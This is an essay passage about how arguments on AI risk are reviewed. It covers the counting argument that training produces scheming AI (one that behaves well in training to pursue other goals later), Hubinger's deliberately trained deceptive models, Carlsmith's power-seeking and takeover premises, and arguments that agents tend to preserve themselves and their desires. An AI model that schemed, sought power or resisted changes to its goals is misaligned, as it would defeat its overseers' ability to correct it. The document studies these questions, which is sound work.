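A scheming AI would behave well during training so that it could pursue other goals later. In a 2023 report, Carlsmith discussed a counting argument for expecting training to produce one. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, while an AI that does well in training without scheming needs fairly specific goals. More possible sets of goals therefore lead to scheming than to doing well without it, so training will probably produce a schemer, other things being equal.

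About three months later, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion. Their example was a neural network trained to add numbers of up to four digits, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A network that gets those 992 right could still give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008. Almost all the possible patterns of answers are wrong on nearly every new problem, so by a counting argument, the network should memorize its 992 answers and learn nothing else. But such networks do learn to solve problems they have not seen.

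Moore's objection about k-XORSAT had the same form, but Belrose and Pope also said where they thought the reasoning goes wrong. The reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which means treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favor one. The result depends on how one divides the possibilities. Under this principle, a die has one chance in six of showing a six if the possibilities are its faces, but one in two if they are "six" and "not six". Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1% or less.

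Carlsmith welcomed the post in a long comment and granted that the version of the argument he preferred was not very rigorous. But he thought a count could still be a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else. In his example, Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It would be strange to feel sure that he did not eat Chinese food. If we then learn that Bob also went golfing, although the city has far more movie theaters than golf courses, we know little more about where he ate. Similarly, learning that networks do not memorize may not help us much in judging whether they scheme.

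Carlsmith added that direct evidence about which goals training favors would matter much more than any count. Belrose and Pope very briefly gave a few reasons to think that training disfavors scheming and left the details for a later post. Their figure of 0.1% therefore has much less support than their criticism of the counting argument. They also did not address two other arguments for scheming in Carlsmith's report.

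Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that they should have counted programs, written as strings of bits, instead of patterns of answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program that adds correctly takes 10 bits, and a program that memorizes takes 20 bits plus many more to fix its answers to new problems. If a computer reads random bits, they will begin with the adding program about once in a thousand times (2¹⁰ is 1,024). They will begin with the memorizing program's 20 bits only about once in a million times, however many ways there are to fill in its answers to new problems. Counted this way, networks that learn to add outnumber those that memorize, which matches what researchers observe.

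Hubinger then applied the same method to goals. If it takes 12 bits to specify the goal people intended, but only 8 to specify that an AI has any long-term goal at all, then schemers come up 2⁴, or 16, times as often. The argument assumes that the second number is smaller than the first. Nobody has measured either for a real system, and Hubinger acknowledged that a critic could dispute the assumption.

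One of the post's authors replied that training a neural network is not like feeding random bits to a computer, and that favoring short programs is a substantial assumption, not indifference. Another commenter worried that people were making major life decisions because they had misunderstood Hubinger's arguments, and asked for a clearer version. Hubinger agreed it was fair to ask why no careful version existed, but was too busy with experiments to write one.

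In the same exchange, the commenter challenged Hubinger's claim that his team's experiments "empirically disprove" the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning. The commenter pointed out that the team had deliberately trained the unwanted behavior into the model, so they had not tested deception that arises by itself. Hubinger conceded that the wording was perhaps too strong.

More than two years later, in May 2026, *Counting arguments in AI safety* reopened the question with a geometry puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle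 to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how to choose the chord, and the post argues that the same is true of a "random" AI.

A commenter replied that friendly goals are a tiny share of the possibilities on almost any way of counting them. The author answered that this was a counting argument about counting arguments and had the same weakness. Only a tiny share of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. Still, the author thought counting arguments provide some evidence, which Belrose and Pope's title denies.

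Hubinger agrees with Belrose and Pope that treating every pattern of answers as equally likely leads to false predictions. They disagree about what to count instead, or whether counting helps at all. Hubinger supplied a precise definition, as Tao had for Deolalikar's undefined notion. His critics deny that it describes real networks, and rereading the argument cannot settle whether it does.

### The forecasting model behind "AI 2027"

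In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. The group reported that hundreds of people had reviewed the text beforehand, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, though some had seen only parts. One appendix contained a model for forecasting when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of the company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply.

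On June 19, 2025, a computational physicist who uses the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, had checked the critique for factual errors. Much of it concerns the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The research organization METR had found that this "time horizon" was growing exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to that pattern and to a faster one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

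With their central estimates, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The next takes 4.05 months, the one after that about 3.6, and so on. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

| Number of doublings | Months since the start | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 29.3 | 256 hours |
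| 20 | 39.5 | about 262,000 hours |
| 30 | 43.1 | about 268 million hours |

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting value does not appear in the formula, so the horizon of an AI that could do only a nanosecond of work at the start would become infinite on the same date. A Reddit user had made a similar change in the full simulation, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

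titotal did not think this made the curve wrong in itself, since it might be a good approximation for a short period. But a curve with such odd properties needs strong evidence, and titotal found very little. The forecasters had also treated the 10% as certain, although the results depend heavily on it. One of their arguments even pointed the wrong way. They noted that companies now release models sooner after training them than they used to. If so, the time between one trained model and the next is longer than the release dates suggest, and progress is slower, not faster. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

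The code was public, but running it was not enough to reveal all these problems. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a reader who had tried the simulation reported being suspicious of the accelerating curve and setting its probability to about zero, but missing how strange it was and several of the other problems.

The forecasters replied briefly in a comment and, some months later, in full in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They accepted that the code had a bug in the part that estimates how much AI speeds up AI research. Fixing it moved their median date by about nine months. This fix, corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and some small corrections of their own together moved the median for this version of the model, with Lifland's estimates, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from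 about 55% to about 30%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had separately moved his own median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication, according to *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. The group has since revised its forecasts again, so the 2029 date is not its current view.

The forecasters conceded that they had not thought through or explained the accelerating curve well enough when they published the model, and that one of their arguments for it was flawed. After more thought, however, they wanted to give the curve more weight than before. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a horizon doubling at a constant rate would never reach. They also expected that an AI able to manage a thousand-year task would need few new skills for a two-thousand-year one, whereas going from one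 minute to two may take more. titotal had doubted an earlier version of this second argument because AI learns from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

The forecasters' first argument is sound if AI will surpass people at tasks of every length. It shows that growth must speed up at some point, but not that it has already started to speed up or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. titotal would not base important decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. The forecasters answer that people have to decide anyway, and that a flawed model is better than intuition alone. Somebody choosing whether to go to law school, for example, is relying on some guess about when AI will transform the job market.

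### Errors that critics settled and premises they did not

| Claim | Time until the main objection | What critics established | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deolalikar's proof | Less than two days after the leak | The proof fails | Nothing among specialists, though Deolalikar did not retract |
| Coherence theorems | About sixteen years, with partial objections earlier | No cited theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies | Whether capable AI will have complete preferences |
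| Counting argument | About three months after Carlsmith's report | Treating every pattern of answers as equally likely gives false predictions | What to count instead, and how much a count proves |
| "AI 2027" model | About two and a half months | A bug in the code and an argument that pointed the wrong way | Whether the accelerating curve is reasonable |

Defenders of these arguments were fairly willing to admit definite mistakes. Thornley's critic accepted the facts about the theorems, Lifland dropped an argument, and the forecasters published how far their dates had moved. Deolalikar admitted much less, but the errors in his proof invalidated it, while these corrections only weakened the case for a conclusion. For example, a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would still have been alarming.

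The long delay in correcting claims about the coherence theorems is the most worrying part of this record. Immerman explained within a week how Deolalikar had misused one of his theorems, but writers on AI safety misdescribed well-known theorems for more than a decade, in a community that discussed them often. Thornley notes that these writers were often vague about which theorems they meant, so many readers probably assumed that somebody else had checked. Wentworth's example shows that even a reader who saw the loophole could describe it without anyone correcting the general claim. A referee specializing in decision theory might well have asked for the exact statement of the theorem.

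### Attempts to organize forum review

In February 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret started a trial of something closer to refereeing on the Alignment Forum. They asked readers to suggest posts, chose some to read critically and in depth, and published their assessments under their own names. They hoped to learn what makes a review useful in a field whose researchers share few methods, and eventually to write guidelines for an official review process. That spring and summer they reviewed a post by Kokotajlo on what people could do with vastly more computing power, and a research agenda on how AI could learn human norms. The trial does not seem to have led to a permanent process.

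LessWrong's annual review has lasted longer. Each winter since December 2019, users have nominated, reviewed and then voted on posts from the previous calendar year. A strong vote uses disproportionately more of a voter's budget than a weak one. In the first round, 59 people voted on 75 posts, and 39 people wrote 120 reviews. The site's team then published a selection of the posts as a set of books.

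The delay gives readers time to see whether an idea has held up, and some change their minds. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's post later lowered their rating of it from +9, the highest the review allows, to +1. But the vote measures how much readers value a post, not whether its argument is correct. Voters don't have to check a post's reasoning, and a post that attracts no nominations isn't reviewed.

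The AI Futures Project advertised a bounty for people who found mistakes in its work, and gave titotal and Johnson $500 each. Kawakami had offered $1 million for a published defect in IUT. The smaller reward was much easier to win because the forecasters had released their code, so anyone could correct a mistake and run it again.

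## What expert reviews of AI risk arguments have found

Writers on AI safety misdescribed the coherence theorems for about sixteen years, partly because no reader had the job of looking them up, as an appointed reviewer does. Journals usually keep reviewers' reports confidential, but a few reviews from this field are public, including a set on Carlsmith's report. The others cover a paper on decision theory and mathematical work by a nonprofit, which belong to the theory behind AI risk research and don't argue that AI is dangerous.

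### A referee's report on a new decision theory

Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose, which matters to people who want to predict or design the choices of a very capable AI. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a new version of the theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

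Their theory differs from the usual one in cases like blackmail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blackmailer is good at predicting people and threatens 90% of those who would pay but 10% of those who would refuse. Paying costs 20 and exposure costs 100. People who would pay lose 18 on average (0.9 × 20), while people who would refuse lose 10 (0.1 × 100). But anyone who has already received a threat loses 20 by paying and 100 by refusing.

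Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory, the victim should consider only the future effects of a choice, and so should pay. Under functional decision theory, the victim should consider what would happen if the theory itself recommended paying or refusing. If it recommended refusing, the blackmailer would probably have foreseen this and left the victim alone, so the victim should refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is right because people who decide this way do better overall.

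The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. He published much of his report on his blog as *On Functional Decision Theory*, which he normally doesn't do. He had recommended that the authors resubmit after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already gone through one round of revision and still had serious problems.

Schwarz thinks it is "insane" to refuse to pay a blackmailer one dollar if paying would prevent ruin. He did not count this disagreement against the paper, because he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads in journals, and neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts. He opposed publication because he thought the paper, despite making a significant point, was unclear, neglected earlier work and did not support its main claims with coherent arguments.

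Several of Schwarz's complaints were specific enough for another specialist to check. Yudkowsky and Soares said that a theorem from James Joyce's book on causal decision theory could easily be adapted to their own theory. Schwarz doubted this, because their theory seems to violate the first two conditions in Joyce's statement of the theorem. He also complained that they did not mention similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, and that they switched between asking what would happen if the agent acted differently and what would happen if the theory recommended something different.

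A more fundamental objection is that the theory requires reasoning from impossible assumptions. The theory's recommendation in a given case is a mathematical fact, so an agent who asks what would happen if the recommendation were different is assuming that a mathematical truth is false. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from such an assumption. The theory therefore needs its own rule for these cases, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they didn't have one.

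Schwarz also disputed the claim that people who follow functional decision theory do better. He argued that among people who have already received a threat, those who pay do better than those who refuse. He also described a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under the theory, he should therefore have children, although he already exists whatever he decides.

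Readers defended the theory. One commenter argued that if predictions are perfect, most of Schwarz's cases are logically impossible, since a perfect predictor would never blackmail someone who would refuse. Schwarz answered that his predictors make occasional mistakes. A well-regarded comment on LessWrong suggested that the victim might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, in which case refusing would prevent the real threat. Schwarz understood the point but found no argument that this possibility should affect a rational choice. A later forum post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, describes the whole debate as an impasse.

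It took a specialist to notice the problem with Joyce's theorem and the missing literature. The referee did not settle the question of blackmail, which forum readers can argue about as well as anyone. Such specialists had said little about the theory in public. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, cites only one earlier public discussion by an academic decision theorist. The rejection did not keep the theory out of academic philosophy. In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in which Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein defend it.

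### The 2016 reviews of MIRI's research

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI. Few people had the background to judge MIRI's work, so Open Philanthropy organized a review of five recent results that MIRI considered noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check, such as a claim about a very distant digit of π. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

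Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the remaining result and wanted it kept confidential, so only the adviser Paul Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research might matter, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare views.

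Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that the work as a whole was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The paper on programs that reason about themselves was an exception. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done it. The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing risk, and they strongly agreed that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

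MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, their lukewarm verdict is weak evidence, because it was likely either way. Mochizuki similarly complains that readers judge his theory before mastering it, but MIRI at least made its prediction in advance. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest among the advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. He may have understood its value better, or people who find a line of research promising may spend longer on it.

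MIRI's staff later said that Open Philanthropy had left out the only one of the papers MIRI had sent that was written for an academic audience. Still, Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts had responded.

The reviews visibly affected a funding decision, which few forum discussions do. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000. It gave that much partly because it did not fully trust its own assessment. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years.

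### How far apart Carlsmith's reviewers were

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, also commissioned reviews of his report on power-seeking AI. Twelve reviewers let him publish their answers, ten under their own names, and a thirteenth, an economist, kept their review private. In its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to comment on each step of the argument and give rough probabilities. The reviewers did not have to recommend accepting or rejecting the report.

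The table gives their estimates for each of Carlsmith's six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true, and for a catastrophe by 2070.

| Reviewer | 1. Systems are feasible | 2. Incentives to build | 3. Safe ones much harder | 4. $1 trillion of damage | 5. Humanity loses power | 6. Existential catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
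| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | none given | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
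| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | regrouped | regrouped | regrouped | regrouped | regrouped | >77% |
| *Carlsmith, 2021* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |

The highest total is almost four million times the lowest. The median is just under 3%, fairly close to Carlsmith's 5%, but only five of the twelve fall between 2% and 12%. The reviewers were not a random sample of experts, and Carlsmith added two of the reviews more than a year after he published his report. The computer scientist may also have misread premise 6. But the reviewers had all worked through the same detailed text, and they still disagreed widely.

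Agreement on a total can also be misleading. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at about 2%. Wallace thought advanced AI was unlikely to be feasible by 2070, but would almost certainly do great damage if the first three premises were true. The engineer thought it would very probably be feasible by then, but was unlikely to do great damage even if those premises were true. News that made advanced AI look closer would therefore greatly raise Wallace's total and hardly change the engineer's.

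Thorstad's total is tiny almost entirely because of his low estimates for premises 3 and 5. If he used Carlsmith's 40% for both and kept his other numbers, he would get about 0.7%. He was skeptical that humanity would lose power permanently and wanted a better argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek power. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, considered Carlsmith's 5% much too low. He expected governments and companies to respond so badly that they would fail even if the technical problem were not very hard.

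Some of the differences may come from the method. In the comments on Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel wrote that he was surprised when his numbers multiplied to 0.4%, since he would have guessed a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He and Soares both distrust long chains of premises, and Soares merged several of them. Lifland complained that the report covers how people might fail to avoid a catastrophe and should also cover how they would reach a state where one is very unlikely.

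The reviewers were more successful at clarifying definitions. Garfinkel proposed replacing Carlsmith's three-part definition of the dangerous systems with a single condition, that a system can accurately predict which actions would give it lasting power over its users. Carlsmith replied with a clear counterexample that anybody can check. The condition would include a system that only writes plans when asked and never acts on them.

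Garfinkel pressed Carlsmith on what it means for humanity to lose power. In Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, computer copies of human minds run the economy, and Garfinkel thought one could argue either way about whether humans had lost power in that world. Carlsmith conceded that a gradual takeover through voluntary trade would be an edge case. Garfinkel also pointed out that large networks of people and machines do most engineering, so the dangerous "system" might be more like a company than a single mind. Carlsmith, who makes a similar concession in his report, replied that Google is an agent in some sense, but that thinking of it as a very big human would often lead to wrong predictions about its behavior.

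Open Philanthropy later paid for a further 21 reviews by superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. They first worked alone and then discussed the questions on a shared platform. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports that the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk was 1%. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises but gave premise 5 only 5%, compared with his 40%. Their numbers also don't fit together well, since multiplying their medians for the premises gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their direct estimate.

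Carlsmith changed his mind only somewhat. The forecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their track record on questions about the distant future. He also thought premise 6 was largely a question of ethics, on which good forecasters have no special authority. These are reasonable grounds, but he could use them to discount almost any group of reviewers who disagreed with him. Schwarz and the supporters of functional decision theory ended up in a similar position in their disagreement about blackmail.

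### Two refereed papers by philosophers

Journals have also published papers on the risk arguments. Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, two years after he circulated it as a working paper. The hypothesis is that AI systems will improve themselves and quickly become far more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that its defenders assume long periods of very fast growth without enough evidence. His reasons are that new ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up the rest, and large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. For example, if each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, a thousandfold increase in work produces only about ten improvements.

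This puts the burden of proof on people who expect an intelligence explosion, but does not show that one is impossible, since self-improving systems might do the extra work fast enough to keep improving. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about much the same question on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, so the referees did not raise an overlooked issue. Thorstad's contribution was to collect the objections and apply them to the best-known philosophical defenses of the hypothesis, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom.

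J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, published in the same journal in 2024, examines the claim that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Gallow uses decision theory to work out which choices are more likely for an agent with randomly chosen desires. Such an agent tends to leave less to chance, keep its present desires and choose options that give it more choices later. Gallow found no similar tendency toward the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

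Part of this was familiar too, since Alex Turner had posted a mathematical argument on LessWrong in 2019 that agents with many different goals will tend to keep their options open. Gallow's negative findings are the more useful addition, because they separate several claims that writers on AI risk often make together. But these findings depend on picking desires at random, and the dispute over counting arguments was about whether anyone can learn much about trained AI systems from random choices.

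A referee who recommends a paper like these vouches for the particular argument it makes. The publication of Thorstad's paper therefore doesn't support his estimate of 0.00002%, which no journal's referees assessed and which depends on several premises the paper does not discuss.

### A journal for alignment research

The Alignment Forum's creators thought an online forum could offer faster and more comprehensive peer review than a journal. Some researchers now want both a forum and a journal. On October 22, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that a new journal for research on aligning AI with human values was open for submissions.

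The Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers, probably between $500 and $2,000 per paper. Researchers can volunteer to review a paper that interests them, as forum readers do, but an editor decides whether they are qualified. Reviewers stay anonymous while they work, and the journal normally names them if it accepts the paper. One reviewer writes a summary for readers that covers the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats. The organizers tried these summaries in the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. They had expected authors and reviewers to quarrel over them, but very few did.

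A published summary would address one of the main drawbacks of refereeing. If Carlsmith had sent his report to an ordinary journal, an editor would have had to turn Soares's and Thorstad's opinions into a single decision, and readers would have learned nothing about the disagreement. But the journal will publish summaries only for papers it accepts. If a paper is rejected, its authors may release the discussion, but they have little reason to if the reviewers found a real mistake.

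The Alignment Journal accepts conceptual arguments if they are "precise enough to be wrong", and it invites refutations of published results. Thornley's criticism of the coherence theorems would probably qualify, but Carlsmith's report might not. Much of the report is about how companies and governments will behave, and the journal is currently unlikely to review work on governance or AI's effects on society. The arguments that most need judgment about the world may therefore still need reviewers elsewhere. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, was considering a program for AI governance in April 2026 (*Team Discussion*, 2026).

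### Whether anyone should review arguments before publication

Some philosophers think science would be better off if journals stopped deciding what gets published. In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, Heesen and Bright (2020) propose that researchers publish their work when they think it is ready and that others review it afterward. They examine how this change would likely affect the production of knowledge, and find each effect positive or neutral where the evidence allows a reasonably confident judgment. They conclude that abolishing review before publication is at least as good as keeping it.

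*Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (Arvan, Bright and Heesen, 2022) adds a mathematical reason to prefer many readers to a few referees. Suppose each reader has a 60% chance of judging a paper correctly, independently of the others. The majority of three readers is right about 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 readers about 98% of the time. If a paper posted online attracts more readers than a journal has referees, the readers' combined verdict should be more reliable than the referees'.

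Forum discussion of AI risk often fails to meet those conditions. Readers see one another's comments and votes, so a hundred readers who follow an early, confident comment may be little more reliable than one. Most posts do not attract a hundred careful readers. The Alignment Journal's organizers say that deep expert review is often lacking for all but the most popular work on forums. They have a journal to promote, but the mistake about coherence theorems lasted a long time, which suggests they are right. The calculation also requires each reader to be right more often than wrong. If readers are right only 40% of the time, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. It is plausible that readers meet this requirement when the question is what a theorem says, but nobody knows whether they meet it for Carlsmith's premise 5.

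Rowbottom, in *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, replies that Heesen and Bright ignore the burden of changing the system and the ways review before publication can reduce bias. Referees who don't know the author's name can't defer to it as readers of a signed post can. *An Opportunity for Reforming Peer Review*, a 2024 Daily Nous guest post that favors open review in philosophy, admits that well-known philosophers might end up running it. Well-known writers could dominate an AI forum in the same way. But appointed referees have biases too. When G. E. Moore and later Gilbert Ryle edited the journal *Mind*, bias toward certain philosophical approaches strongly affected what it published.

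Heesen and Bright's case therefore better supports letting people post arguments about AI risk without permission than relying on whoever happens to comment. They object to review as a condition of publication, and a field can appoint reviewers after an argument is public, as Open Philanthropy did for Carlsmith. The Alignment Journal likewise requires authors to post a preprint. Rowbottom's point about cost instead favors open posting here, because the forums already exist and somebody has to pay the reviewers. The journal's organizers think an average of about $3,000 per paper would be reasonable.

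## What a non-specialist can infer from each kind of check

Most people who need an opinion about a proof or an AI risk argument will never check it themselves. They may know only that a journal accepted it, or that it has been on a forum for two years and people still cite it. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) argues that laypeople mostly decide what to believe by deciding whom to believe, and that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can do this well. To do so, laypeople need to judge whether a speaker has the relevant expertise, is honest, and responds to the evidence and arguments others raise.

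### Whether avoiding peer review counts against an author

Anderson lists several signs that a speaker is not responsive in this way, starting with evasion of peer review. This includes refusing to share data or methods, not submitting research to refereed journals, and going to the press before making one's case to experts. Taken literally, this criterion counts against many writers on AI risk, who post their arguments on forums and never send them to a journal.

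Anderson's reason for the criterion also applies outside journals. Laypeople can't tell whether a scientist has drawn the right conclusion from an experiment, so they need some outward sign that the scientist reasons carefully. She proposes checking whether the scientist answers other inquirers' demands for justification. People who ignore experts' counterarguments give outsiders no reason to think their claims rest on evidence.

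A mathematician can fail the criterion as worded and still do what Anderson's reason for it requires. Perelman never sent his preprints to a journal, but he published his argument where every expert could read it, and he answered their questions.

Deolalikar followed formal procedure more closely. He wrote to experts before the press heard of his proof, and he later sent a revision to a journal's referees. But he kept that revision private, which made him less accountable to his critics than before, because the readers who had found the errors could not see whether he had fixed them.

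Mochizuki submitted his papers to a journal in the month he posted them, according to Project LANA, and the journal accepted them. He therefore passes the criterion, but it is harder to say whether he answers his critics. Another of Anderson's warning signs, "dialogic irrationality", is repeating a claim after a public refutation without responding to it. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says that no fossils show a transition between species. A paleontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the other person repeats the claim. A reader who knows nothing about fossils can see that this doesn't answer the paleontologist. A reply that two of the animals were reptiles would have been false, but it would have had the form of an answer.

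Mochizuki's replies do have that form, though some are oddly indirect. Woit notes in *ABC is Still a Conjecture* that Mochizuki's 65-page manuscript from 2021 never names Scholze or Stix, and calls the critics the "redundant copies school". More recently, Mochizuki has engaged directly with questions from LANA. Adam Topaz, a LANA member, outlined in Lean the logic leading up to the disputed step. Mochizuki's group then wrote rough code for the step itself and went through it with Topaz, but this did not settle the matter.

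So Anderson's criteria can expose an author who refuses correction, but they can't expose one who keeps answering critics and still has no proof.

### When agreement adds evidence

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until trustworthy experts reach a consensus, and then to accept it even if a few experts dissent. This works well for the abc conjecture, since a layperson loses nothing by treating it as open. It is less helpful for AI risk, because governments and companies have to make decisions about AI even though Carlsmith's reviewers were far from a consensus. If they act as if the risk were zero, they are not suspending judgment.

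When experts have not reached a consensus, counting how many are on each side can mislead a layperson. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if the guru is usually reliable, learning that a thousand followers agree gives an outsider no further evidence about whether the guru is right.

Suppose two people, X and Y, both believe a claim. The strength of this evidence depends on how much likelier their agreement is if the claim is true than if it is false. That ratio is the product of two others:

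P(X believes it, if true) / P(X believes it, if false)

× P(Y believes it, if X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it, if X does and it is false)

The first ratio measures how much evidence X's opinion provides, and the second measures how much Y's adds. If Y always copies X, the second ratio is 1/1, so Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y copies X 80% of the time whether or not X is right, since 0.8/0.8 is also 1. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

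Suppose a reader approves of 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones. That reader's approval doubles the odds that an argument is sound. If ten such readers judge independently and all approve, the odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but if nine of them copy the first, the odds only double.

Y's agreement can count even if Y knows X's opinion. Goldman includes people who study X's reasons, look for counterarguments that X missed, and agree only after finding that those counterarguments fail. LANA did something similar with Scholze and Stix's criticism. Its members got stuck in the same part of the proof but did not think the inconsistent loop was the obstacle. People who were merely copying Scholze and Stix would have blamed the loop too. The group also includes Mochizuki's colleague Hoshi and outsiders such as Kedlaya.

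In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that siding with the greater number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not always true and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle is easy to apply too harshly. A student who compares several teachers' records before choosing one to follow has exercised some judgment, even if the student then copies everything that teacher says. The formula can allow for this, because such a student is more likely to copy someone who is right, but an outsider who sees only the copying would wrongly ignore the student's opinion.

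It is hard to establish that the journal that published Mochizuki's proof checked it independently, since his colleagues handled the papers and the referees are anonymous. The referees may have worked through Corollary 3.12 themselves, or they may have relied on assurances from people close to Mochizuki. If they relied on assurances, five favorable reports would be only slightly stronger evidence than one. The journal's acceptance, Saïdi's favorable review and the endorsements of close collaborators may largely reflect one group's opinion rather than three separate judgments.

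A lay reader can also consider what the people involved stand to gain. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Some of the difference may be innocent, for example if companies mostly paid for studies of drugs that already looked promising. But a reader who knows nothing about cancer drugs still has a reason to trust a favorable study less when the manufacturer paid for it.

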